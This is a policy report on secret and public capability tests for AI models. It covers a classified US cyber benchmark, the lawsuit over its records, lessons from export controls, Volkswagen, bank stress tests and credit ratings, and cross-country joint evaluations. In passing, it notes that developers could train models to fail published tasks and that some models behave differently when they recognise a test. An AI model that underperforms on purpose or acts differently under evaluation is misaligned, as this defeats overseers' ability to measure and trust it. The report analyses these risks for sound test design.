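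The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Observers had expected to read the framework because the order does not classify it, though it does classify the benchmark. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official's reply that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. More companies saw the framework at a meeting on 4 August, but Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House would share the details only with a select group.

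Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several offices take part in the government's review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because an early version's score may be a poor guide to the final product's.

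If these accounts are right, a benchmark score alone does not decide which models are covered. A closed model that solves 24 of the 40 tasks could be covered while an open model that solves 30 is not, even though anyone could download the open one. The term "state-of-the-art" may also mean that the threshold rises as the best models improve, as it does under the EU's definition.

More than two months after the meeting, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

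### The records lawsuit

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participating companies and the scheme's legal basis. It sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

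The government soon produced 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything in them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. The administration then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

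On 30 October the government sent the group an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as its record on the scheme's legal authority
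- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners who could use a covered model before release

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that the draft order was privileged. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

In the index, the government applied the exemption for national security secrets to the framework. That exemption covers only properly classified records, yet in August an official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that not everything unclassified needs to be public. A judge might want this discrepancy explained. Perhaps part of the framework is classified, or someone classified it later.

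The messages also begin on 25 June, more than five weeks before the threshold was due. Officials may therefore have been clearing partners for a "covered model" before there was a test for deciding which models were covered. Alternatively, whoever wrote the index in October may have applied the label in hindsight.

### What is known about the test

| | Known or reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | They measure "advanced cyber capabilities" | How many there are, what skills they need, how many attempts a model gets, whether refusals are off |
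| Threshold | It is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate" | The score, and whether it rises as models improve |
| Covered models | Closed-source and state-of-the-art, according to leaks; the index implies at least one | Their names, and who decides in practice |
| Appeals | The order gives companies no enforceable rights | Whether the framework offers an informal way to object |
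| Use | The White House says the framework is complete | Whether the benchmark is finished, and whether any decision has relied on it |

The last row matters most for judging the case. The official's statement on 3 August was about the framework, not the benchmark, so any criticism or defence of the benchmark's quality is guesswork.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards the leading models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. It says OpenAI could hardly treat the request about GPT-5.6 as optional after the government took Fable 5 off the market.

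The administration replies that testing is voluntary and the order rules out licensing. That is correct about the order, but its disclaimer is narrow. It provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the order. Kessler then told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the order's pathway.

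For the few American companies with the most capable closed models, the scheme therefore works a lot like licensing, but without some protections that licence applicants usually get, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The reply is more convincing for everyone else. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out, and the framework doesn't restrict open models.

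### How far the reasons for secrecy go

Models memorise published tasks, developers can train models to fail them, and publishing tasks built on unfixed software flaws would reveal those flaws to attackers. The Federal Reserve has also cited the risk of gaming to justify not disclosing the models it uses in bank stress tests.

These are good reasons to hide the 40 tasks but much weaker reasons to hide everything else. Suppose the NSA announced that its test has 40 tasks in network intrusion and exploit writing, allows five attempts at each with refusals off, and covers any model that solves 20. Attackers would not learn from this how to break into anything. A published threshold might help a developer game the test by aiming for 19, but the developer would find it hard to hit 19 reliably on tasks it had never seen. The government might also fear that adversaries could infer from the threshold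 how strong an attack its networks can withstand. That worry is somewhat justified if the tasks copy real government networks, but a score of 20 out of 40 alone would reveal very little.

A developer could lose a lot from full secrecy. If the NSA told it only that its new model was covered, it wouldn't know whether the model had solved 20 tasks or 35, so it couldn't tell whether luck had decided the result. It would also have no way to argue that some tasks were broken.

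A secret suite quite likely has broken tasks, since even the public SWE-bench Verified contained dozens. Fewer people would read it, so its errors would probably last longer.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could cover a model that solves 21 tasks but not a rival model that solves 26, and no outsider would see both scores. The Center for American Progress imagines a president restricting one company's model while allowing one from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that this has happened.

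The suspicion is still hard to dismiss because of the government's history with Anthropic. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found earlier government actions against the company, including the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless". But the administration also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had a contract to supply the Defense Department's classified systems. That makes it less likely that the June controls were meant only to punish Anthropic.

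### Designs between full secrecy and full publication

The table compares five ways to keep a test partly secret.

| Design | Do developers get fair notice? | Can they contest a result? | Would outsiders notice selective use? | Can outsiders check the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public specification, held-out tasks | Mostly | Partly | Only if scores are public too | Partly |
| Rotating tasks | No | No | No | No |
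| Sample tasks | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Cleared outside reviewers | No | Yes, if the reviewers hear appeals | Yes, if they see every result | Yes, but only a few people |
| Delayed publication | No | Usually too late | Yes, later, if scores are included | Yes, later |

With a public specification, the government would publish the mix of easy and hard tasks, the threshold of 20, and everything else except the tasks themselves. A developer could write 40 practice tasks to match. If its model solved 24 of them, and both suites were equally hard, the official score would probably be between 15 and 33 (a 95% range, assuming independent tasks). This would give the developer a useful warning but little legal certainty. Writing 400 practice tasks would narrow the range only to about 18 to 30 at the same success rate, because the official suite would still be small.

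Rotating the tasks limits the damage from leaks, which makes it safer to be open about everything else, though it solves none of the four problems in the table. Suppose the NSA has a bank of 200 tasks and draws 40 at random for each model. If a developer recovers all 40 tasks from its last test, about eight of them will appear in the next one. Even eight could matter, because a model able to solve 60% of the tasks would be expected to solve 24, but only about 19 if its developer trained it to fail those eight.

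Using each task only once would prevent this, but at the 100 hours per task assumed in the earlier cost estimate, it would take 4,000 hours of work for every model tested. Stopping developers from logging the test, as the European Commission can, would take far less work.

Sample tasks help outsiders judge quality, as long as officials don't pick the best ones. The NSA could write 50 tasks, publish ten at random and use the other 40. If eight of the 50 were broken, roughly the proportion OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, the ten samples would include at least one broken task about 86% of the time. Security researchers would then have a good chance of finding the problem, and the NSA would know to check the rest.

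Reviewers with security clearances could examine all 40 tasks, including those built on unpublished flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres would suit this design. The reviewers could also hear appeals. If a model solved exactly 20 tasks and the developer doubted one of them, they could read the record of that attempt and rerun the test without showing the developer the task. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's study show how much of a reviewer's evidence can be removed before publication. The reviewers would therefore need the right to publish at least their verdict and the number of tasks they had rejected.

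Delayed publication suits tasks that are no longer in use. Each year the NSA could publish the 40 retired tasks with every tested model's score, so that researchers could look for bad tasks and for models that were treated differently despite similar scores. It would have to withhold tasks based on unfixed flaws until those flaws were fixed, and some biological tasks might never be safe to publish. A yearly release would also come too late for a company whose product is off the market, since the dispute over Fable 5 lasted only 19 days.

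The government could combine these designs. It could publish the specification and ten samples before testing, then tell each developer its score. Cleared reviewers could decide appeals within ten days, and the government could release the old tasks and scores after the NSA had replaced them. Only the live tasks and any old ones that were still dangerous would stay secret. The 2026 scheme keeps much more secret, including the procedure for asking whether a model is covered.

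## Evidence from other regulated industries

Governments have long used tests to decide which computers need an export licence, which cars can be sold and how much capital a bank must hold. The people who wrote those tests resemble the candidates to write evaluations for AI. Officials chose the speed above which a computer needed a licence and the laboratory procedure for testing cars. The US Federal Reserve wrote secret models for banks, banks wrote their own models, and private agencies rated bonds. These five cases are known mostly because something went wrong, so they show how such tests can fail but not how often.

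### A computer speed limit that kept rising

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), to keep supercomputers from foreign weapons designers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limit changed. The figures from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

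| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which means it doubled about once a year.

The 1996 change also left exporters to judge whether they needed a licence, based on what they knew about the buyer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report from Congress's auditors, reports that several exporters shipped computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence in 1997. Russia agreed to move 16 IBM computers out of one laboratory only after two years of negotiations.

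Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that set the threshold in statute. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, required exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, and several departments then had ten days to object. The president could raise the threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months, a period Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. With speeds doubling every year, computers would have become about 40% faster during a six-month wait.

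The justification had to cover every military use that a faster computer would allow. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known uses. Industry expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS came from that sales forecast rather than from the danger.

Buyers could also link uncontrolled machines into clusters, which had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by May 1999. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was "outdated and invalid". A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called it a poor benchmark. In January 2001, President Clinton wanted to end the controls, but the 1997 law required them, and in 2003 the House narrowly voted against repealing that law.

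The government finally replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the new measure counts only high-precision calculations. It multiplies the number performed per second by 0.9 for vector supercomputers, a specialised design useful in weapons work, and by 0.3 for other machines. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted calculations per second, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion actual calculations per second, and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

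This was a better measure, but it still became outdated. Officials sent Congress another report in June 2016 so they could raise the new limit, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

In the 2006 change, officials converted some of the older limits by finding a chip that scored about the same as the old limit and calculating its score on the new scale. An AI regulator could do the same with an old model when it replaces the hypothetical suite of 40 computer-security tasks. As part of the 2006 change, the Bureau of Industry and Security also admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS figure elsewhere in its regulations when raising the main limit. A law should therefore state its threshold in one place and refer to it everywhere else.

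Clusters have an AI equivalent too. Two models that each solve 15 of the 40 tasks might solve 24 between them, and testing one model at a time would not reveal this.

The comparison is weaker on when to raise a limit. An export licence requirement achieves little once foreign buyers can get the same computer elsewhere. But if every new AI model could solve 20 tasks, the models would be just as dangerous as before, and duties such as reporting incidents would still be useful.

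### A published car test that Volkswagen's software detected

US regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds. Publishing the sequence gave manufacturers fair notice and made their results comparable. It also let Volkswagen program its diesel cars to detect the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel.

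Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

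Volkswagen diesels from as early as the 2009 model year passed the official test despite high emissions in ordinary use. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured those emissions in 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that federal and Californian regulators then demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second engine setting, meant to run only during certification tests.

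Within about a week, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests designed to find such software, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Officials refused to reveal what the extra tests were. The published test stayed in place, so honest manufacturers still knew what standard they had to meet.

The EU added a road test with portable equipment, which has applied to new types of car since September 2017. At first the EU let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from earlier ones, which makes this the clearest success among the five histories.

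The problem it solves also exists in AI, where some models behave differently when they show signs of recognising a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the car. A model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so a ban on deliberate cheating would not be enough, and the behaviour may be harder to find.

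A road test is also harmless, but a tester can't let a model attack real companies to see how it behaves outside the laboratory. The tester could instead send unannounced tasks through ordinary customer accounts, using targets that the tester owns. Those tasks would measure the model with its refusals on, so they could supplement a test of its full ability but not replace it.

### Secret bank models that became public

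Every year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. Since 2020 the result has determined part of the capital each bank must hold. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8.5%, the bank must keep an extra 3.5% of those assets as capital, plus an allowance for dividends.

This is close to a trigger test, but the duty grows with the estimated loss instead of starting at a single threshold. AI duties could sometimes work the same way. If the required security increased gradually between 15 and 30 solved tasks, one task solved by luck would matter much less.

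The Fed published its stress-test scenarios but not its full models, partly to stop banks from arranging their assets to suit the models. Banks complained that the opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unfair results (Hintze 2026). Their trade groups sued in December 2024 and accused the Fed of violating due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, in a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. In May 2025 the two sides paused the case and the Fed agreed to disclose its models, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. No court had ruled by then on whether the secrecy was legal.

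In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) invited comments on the models themselves. Critics feared that publication would encourage gaming, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* noted. On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the final reforms by six votes to one (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is Chinese: Bao, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, lists these changes:

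- The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.
- Banks with large trading businesses face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss counts.
- From 2028, a bank's requirement depends on the average of its last two results.

The Fed expects yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half. Averaging two years of results would achieve that on its own if each year's result were independent, because when a new result replaces one from two years earlier, the average moves by only half the difference between them. Averaging makes requirements steadier but does not make the estimates more accurate.

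Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, who thinks the tests are hollow and that the Fed should use them to look for weaknesses rather than to set capital. The reforms are two months old, so it's too early to know whether the critics are right.

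Because of the dispute over the method, the 2026 test did not work as a trigger and had no direct legal effect. The Fed ran it mostly on the previous year's models while it reviewed the comments, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). It also froze the banks' existing requirements until 2027 (FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). In the June results, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that this would not change their requirements.

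Like the banks, AI developers face a secret test, the classified US benchmark. The Fed's reforms support publishing the scoring rules and letting companies comment on them, but offer less support for publishing the tasks. A bank that adjusts to a published model has to change what it owns, which may make it somewhat safer. Training an AI model to fail published tasks does not make it any safer.

### Banks' own models and a floor under the results

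Regulators have also let large banks write part of their own test. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international rules, accepted banks' own models for trading losses in 1996 and for loans in 2004. A national supervisor had to approve each model.

Banks had a lot to gain from a low estimate. If a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% requires €8 million. If the bank's model puts the weight at 40%, the same loan requires only €3.2 million.

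In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of asking banks to model the same hypothetical assets. For one trading portfolio, 15 banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from roughly €13 million to €34 million. In a second study, the committee compared how 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. It calculated that differences in method could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point.

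Evidence from Germany suggests that those differences came from self-interest rather than honest disagreement. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain did so more. Approval by a supervisor had not prevented the underreporting.

The Committee's main remedy, agreed in December 2017, was an *output floor*. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the bank's models give €50 billion and the formula gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank must then hold €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

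The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025, at 50%, and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. It is too early to judge the floor's full effect. It will limit how much a bank can gain from a lenient model, but banks whose results are above the floor can still estimate the risk of the same loan differently.

AI companies' own capability thresholds resemble these arrangements, except that developers usually choose the threshold as well as the method. A law could set a minimum for their results too. A public institute would run an inexpensive standard protocol on each AI model, and the developer's score would count as no less than a fixed share of the institute's score.

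Copying the banks' 72.5% floor would be a mistake. If the model solved 24 of the 40 tasks in the institute's run, the floor would be 17.4, which is below a threshold of 20. The model would have to solve 28 tasks in that run before the floor alone triggered any duties. With a single threshold, the floor has to be 100%, so that developers can raise the institute's result but not lower it.

The Basel Committee's experiment is also worth copying. Before relying on several AI verifiers, a government could give them all the same model and publish how much their scores differed.

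### Private judges paid by the companies they rate

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began using credit ratings in its rules. Brokers could hold less capital against bonds that had high ratings from agencies the SEC recognised, and other regulators also came to rely on ratings. The agencies decided what deserved a top rating. The companies selling the bonds paid for most of the ratings and could take their business to another agency.

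The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006. The rating agencies' models badly underestimated the effect of a nationwide fall in house prices, so the source of the agencies' income wasn't the only cause.

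More competition among rating agencies doesn't seem to have helped. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a third large agency, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which private regulators compete for the companies they oversee.

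Government control over the methods might make a difference. A 2006 US law required recognised credit rating agencies to register but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings. The FRONTIER Act would give an official control over AI verifiers' methods, but each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, as bond sellers do with rating agencies.

In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. This weakened ratings' role in triggering legal requirements, but regulators had to find other ways to measure risk, and bond issuers still pay for most ratings. Congress also had the SEC study a system in which someone other than the issuer would choose the rating agency for certain securities, but the SEC hasn't adopted one.

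An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a system could work (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A government could do the same with AI verifiers, but there are only a handful of large developers, so a verifier might still hope to work for one of them later.

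### Patterns across the histories

In four of the five cases, companies exploited whatever part of the test they could predict or choose. Computer buyers stayed below the limit for each machine, and Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during the published test. Banks adjusted their own risk estimates, and bond sellers could choose their rating agency. The stress tests are the exception so far, since nobody has shown that banks are exploiting the newly published models.

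Someone other than the usual tester often exposed the fault by measuring the same thing in another way. University researchers tested cars outside the laboratory, and the Basel Committee gave many banks the same portfolio to assess. Such checks are easier to repeat in AI than in banking, where nobody can rerun a recession, because evaluators can copy a model and run it hundreds of times.

Most remedies took much longer than the 18 months for which SWE-bench Verified stayed useful.

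| Test | Clear warning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer speed limit | 1995 study | New measure in 2006 |
| Car emissions | 2014 road measurements | Extra US tests in 2015, EU road tests from 2017 |
| Bank stress tests | 2024 lawsuit | Rules adopted in 2026, averaging from 2028 |
| Banks' own models | 2013 comparisons | Floor agreed in 2017, full effect in the EU due in 2030 |
| Credit ratings | Mass downgrades in 2007–08 | Ratings removed from US rules after 2010, payment system unchanged |

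The EPA was fastest because it already had the power to test cars in ways it hadn't announced. An AI regulator with the same power could change its tasks or prompts as soon as it suspected gaming, without waiting for a new law.

Regulators introduced the European road tests and the output floor as second tests that companies had less control over, and kept the existing ones. Who writes the first test then matters less, but someone independent still has to write the second.

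AI regulators would have less evidence to work with than the EPA or the Basel Committee. Instruments can measure nitrogen oxides directly, and banks have decades of loan records, but nobody has comparable records linking test scores to the harm AI models cause. Even with those loan records, banks' estimates for the same portfolio differed by a factor of about two and a half. Results would probably differ more among AI developers who wrote their own tests.

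## Joint tests and mutual recognition between countries

Two countries that test the same AI model with the same questions can get noticeably different scores. Government institutes have compared their methods in three joint exercises since 2024, and they came closest to agreement after sharing their code and records as well as their results. No government appears to have promised to accept another's capability test in place of its own.

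### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it worldwide. The model solves 24 of the 40 tasks in the invented computer-security suite.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who wrote it | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations | Parliament and Council; the Commission can change the figure | Yes |
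| United States: California | More than 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the strictest rules | State legislature | Yes |
| United States: federal | A classified benchmark of cyber capability | Several federal departments | Outsiders can't tell |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions on how advanced and risky the system is | The National Assembly created the duty, and the government set the figure by decree | Probably |
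| United Kingdom | None in law | Nobody | No |

The score of 24 does not affect whether the model meets any of the published triggers. If the company had reached the same score with only 6 × 10^25 operations, the model would have met the EU's trigger but not California's or South Korea's.

A developer can calculate its training compute once and report the same figure everywhere, so governments hardly need an agreement about it. They would need one for capability scores, but the only capability test in the table is secret.

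Most other countries have even less law to coordinate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's duty is to assess and reduce risks, which the study counts separately. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. The study excluded defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, so it would have missed any counterpart to the classified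 American test.

Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that differing rules cost AI companies little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Capability tests would change that, because each government would need access to the model and each separate test suite would have to be kept current. If maintaining one suite takes ten full-time staff, as estimated earlier, maintaining twenty would take 200.

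### The network and its joint exercises

The institutes work together in NAAIMES, whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Nine of the ten members are in the twenty-jurisdiction study, and seven of those nine (all but the EU and France) have no evaluation duty that a foreign test result could satisfy.

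| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia; the UK ran the hacking tasks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; hacking tasks |
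| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking | Two models in each part | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

The 2024 exercise gives the clearest comparison because three institutes published scores for the same model on the same questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model initially scored 89.9% on the maths problems in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples.

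The teams then exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted answers from the model's text differently and that they had set different token limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, 0.2 points below the American one. On the 40-task suite, the original gap of 6.5 points would be two or three tasks.

The gap was larger on reading comprehension, where the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The model scored 82.7 in the US, where the institute let it reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions. With basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. None of the institutes had made a mistake. But a difference of 9.4 points on the 40 tasks could mean that the model solves 20 in one country and 16 in another.

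Grading answers for harm is harder than grading maths. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second exercise, an AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, and on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. The model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

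National law can also change the right answer. One prompt assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was under copyright, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that its copyright had expired there in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Reproducing the poem could therefore count as a failure in Britain but not in Canada.

Hacking tasks avoid most of this, because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, but choosing the tasks is difficult. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the institutes tested two models on two public benchmarks. The models solved about 10% and 8% of Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, but about 68% and 57% of Intercode, which has 79 mostly easier ones. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any other variable the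 institutes examined, including prompts and tools. If two countries each set a legal threshold of 50%, the law using Intercode would cover both models and the law using Cybench would cover neither.

### Relying on another country's score

A government could probably rely on a foreign result if it received the full record of every attempt and could rerun some of them. It could correct misread answers from the records alone by marking the saved answers again, but it would need a new run if a token limit had stopped the model too early.

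Agreeing on the method first also helps. For the hacking part of the second exercise, the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and used the same software, which sped up the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

But the exercises were easier than a real trigger test would be. The institutes mostly used public questions and models that anyone can download, and no company's legal duties depended on the scores. The network warned readers not to treat the second exercise as evidence of whether a model was suitable for release. If a positive result could delay an American product, a foreign institute might be less willing to share its logs, and the company would have a strong reason to look for errors in them.

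### Legal tools, from shared methods to equivalence

Suppose the British institute finds that a model solves 18 of the 40 tasks. Britain has set its threshold at 20 and the EU at 16. How much the British result matters in the EU depends on what the two have agreed.

The least ambitious agreement covers only *shared methods*. The EU would still run its own test, but the two scores would be comparable. Voluntary shared methods already exist for AI. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and plans more on AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members and companies at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 had not agreed on how flexible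 a common report template should be. Without a common template, a foreign regulator may not get the details it needs to check a score.

Under a system of *accepted test data*, the EU would accept the British score and records as evidence, apply its own threshold of 16 and cover the model. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has had such a system for chemicals since 1981. Members must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed OECD test guidelines and rules of good practice, which national inspectors check. Each country still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe.

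This is probably the best approach for capability tests, because countries share the expensive work while each makes its own political choice of threshold. Governments would need agreed test guidelines, inspectors who understand elicitation, and full scores rather than only verdicts. Nothing comparable appears to exist for AI. The guidelines would also have to describe how to choose and replace tasks, since hacking tasks go out of date much faster than most chemical tests.

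*Accreditation* extends trust to laboratories outside government. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires competent staff, suitable methods, good records and estimates of measurement error. A national body checks each laboratory, and many of these bodies recognise one another's decisions. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a given method properly, but not that the method measures the right thing. Somebody would therefore have to write the 40-task suite before anyone could accredit a laboratory to run it.

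Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which several of them measure the same sample. The 2024 exercise was similar, with Llama as the sample. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That body could require evaluators to pass the same kind of exercise before it accredits them.

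Under *mutual recognition of certificates*, a body in one country certifies that a product meets the other country's rules. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment, and each kept its own rules. Under a similar agreement for AI, the British institute would run the EU's test and certify that the model had crossed the EU's threshold. The EU would have to give the institute the tasks and trust it to keep them secret. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, but this route doesn't cover the classification of general-purpose models.

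*Full equivalence* means a country treats compliance with another's law as compliance with its own. The EU does this for parts of financial regulation, and the Commission can withdraw its approval. The EU would have to accept the British outcome for the model that solves 18 tasks and leave that model uncovered, even though it had crossed the EU's own threshold. Equivalence therefore makes sense only between countries that want roughly the same level of protection. There is so little binding law outside the EU that there is hardly anything yet to declare equivalent.

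*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify national systems of AI regulation. Countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced chips. That would be a powerful incentive, but Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case.

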